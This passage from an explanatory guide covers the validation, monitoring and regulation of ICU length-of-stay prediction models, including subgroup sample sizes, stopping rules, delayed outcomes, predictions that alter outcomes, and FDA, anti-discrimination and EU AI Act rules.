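If the observed accuracy is 70%, the margin of error is plus or minus 9 percentage points for 100 patients, 5 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. The true accuracy in a subgroup of 100 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Sensitivity is less certain because it is calculated only from the patients who stay long. If 48 of the 100 patients do, the margin around a sensitivity of 70% is 13 points.

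A unit that makes four predictions a day and has the racial mix of MIMIC-IV would need about eight months to collect 100 stays by Black patients, more than six years to collect 1,000, and 21 months to collect 100 stays by Hispanic patients. A single unit therefore can't rule out a moderate gap between groups before launch. It can pool results with similar units while still checking each unit's results separately, restrict the model to uses where a gap would do little harm, or keep measuring after launch and acknowledge in the meantime that it doesn't know whether there is a gap.

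A stopping rule is easiest to agree on before anyone is attached to the model. Suppose a team expects 70% accuracy and will switch the model off if accuracy over the last 200 patients falls below 60%. If accuracy is still 70%, a given set of 200 patients triggers the rule about once in a thousand times. If true accuracy has fallen to 55%, the rule triggers 92% of the time, but if it has fallen only to 60%, the rule triggers about half the time. A stricter rule would catch smaller declines but would also stop the model more often when accuracy has not fallen.

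More frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied every week to a fresh set of patients, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The team also needs a named person with the authority to turn the model off, and triggers that work before outcomes are known, such as a missing laboratory feed.

A silent trial can't show how people will react to the predictions. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that staff may trust the model where it is wrong (automation bias) or learn to ignore it. If flags are right less often for one group, staff may start to dismiss them for everyone in that group, including the patients for whom they are right. A gradual launch, one unit at a time, gives the hospital a chance to see these reactions while few patients are affected.

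### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

Once the model is running, the outcomes of short stays are known before those of long stays. For example, a model with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity might be applied at hour 24 to 100 patients, 48 of whom will stay past a threshold of 60 hours. A day later, 30 patients have left, all after short stays, and the model had flagged nine of them. Every flag with a known outcome is therefore wrong, so a dashboard would show a precision of zero, although the true figure will be 68% once all 100 outcomes are known.

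The remedy is to group patients by arrival time and score each group only after everyone in it has passed hour 60. A patient still in the unit then already counts as a long stay, so the delay is 36 hours from the prediction. Many record systems calculate length of stay only at discharge, and a report built on that field will keep leaving out the longest stays. In the invented cohort of 1,000 patients from the section on selecting patients, about 8 of every 100 patients in the unit at hour 24 are still there on day ten.

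Predictions of the exact number of days have no such cut-off. For these, the team can wait until nearly all patients have left the unit or use time-to-event methods, which can include those still there.

### When acting on a prediction changes the stay

A harder problem is that staff can change the outcome by acting on the prediction. Suppose 100 flagged patients would include 70 long stays if staff did nothing, and early planning prevents 15 of them. Only 55 long stays are then recorded, so measured precision falls from 70% to 55% because the program is working. If the team recalibrates the model to these outcomes, similar patients will get lower probabilities, fewer will pass the cut-off and receive early planning, and the long stays will return.

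Predictions can also cause the outcomes they forecast. If nurses don't request a ward bed for a patient who is predicted to have a long stay, the patient may stay longer because no bed is available. The alleged 1% target for nH Predict is an extreme example. If staff end rehabilitation close to the projected day, recorded stays will match the projections regardless of what patients needed, and the model will appear highly accurate. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that a model retrained on such records learns to repeat its own mistakes.

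To separate the model's accuracy from its effects, a hospital needs some patients whose care the prediction didn't influence. It could hide the prediction for a random tenth of patients. At four admissions a day, that makes about 146 patients a year, enough to estimate their rate of long stays to within 8 percentage points. Rajkomar and colleagues mention another option, a stepped-wedge trial, in which units start using the model at different times until all of them have it. If the start dates are random, the hospital can use the units still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the predictions.

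Either design should also record ICU readmissions and deaths after discharge. Discharging patients too early shortens the average stay and can make the model look more accurate on short stays, so it would appear to be an improvement if length of stay were the only measure.

### Changes in staff, beds and records

The relation between first-day illness and length of stay can change even if nobody acts on the predictions, and it probably did change over the years covered by MIMIC-IV. SCCM's article lists influenza seasons, local outbreaks, new treatments and insurers' practices among the causes, and recommends routine monitoring and, where necessary, local recalibration.

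For length of stay, the most informative record may be a dated log of hospital changes. If a step-down unit opens on 1 March and the model predicts more long stays than occur from that week on, the team has a likely explanation and can recalibrate on patients admitted since. Without the date, the team would have to look for a cause among dozens of inputs that haven't changed. The log should also cover staffing, night-time discharge rules, ward closures and new versions of the record system.

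Missing or out-of-range inputs can trigger an alert the same day. A unit with four predictions a day has about 120 outcomes a month, enough to compare the average predicted probability with the actual share of long stays. Subgroup results should accumulate over a longer period, because a monthly figure for a group with five patients is too noisy to interpret.

### Rules on such tools

In the United States, the first legal issue is whether the model is a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, sets out its current view. It replaced a version only three weeks older, and the agency's website still listed it as final in September. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria in it come from a statute. Decision-support software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four:

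- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion is hard to apply to ICU models. The agency defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and says that routine vital signs taken at separate times generally don't amount to one. A regression on one blood pressure reading and a patient's age would probably meet the criterion, but a recurrent network that uses a day of near-continuous monitor data probably wouldn't. A model that uses the highest and lowest of 24 hourly readings is a borderline case.

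The fourth criterion makes explanations legally important. A nurse can't review the basis of a prediction if the screen labels a normal temperature as a fever.

Lawyers disagree about one of this year's changes. According to National Law Review, the agency no longer counts time-critical decisions among the features that make software fail the third criterion, and it has adopted a lenient policy towards some software that gives only a single recommendation. But JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says that software for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device. Both could be right if urgency now counts under the fourth criterion, because staff in a hurry can't check the software's reasoning. A hospital shouldn't rely on either summary without advice.

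A model used for bed planning may not need to meet these criteria. The same statute separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, as FDA staff explained in an earlier webinar, and a forecast of how many beds will be free on Thursday seems to fit that description. The same model could lose the exclusion if the hospital intended doctors to use it to decide who should leave intensive care. Yu and colleagues, for instance, describe their 72-hour label as bearing on the choice between continued intensive care and a step-down unit, which is a treatment decision.

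Anti-discrimination law applies whether or not the software is a medical device. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Leaving race out of a length-of-stay model doesn't end that duty, since nearly all such models use age. Another federal rule from 2024 required certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools supplied with them, including how developers tested those tools for fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing much of this requirement.

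The European Union's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. For anyone planning to use a model in Europe, the Act's current consolidated text is a more reliable source for the deadlines than published compliance guides, many of which still give the original dates.
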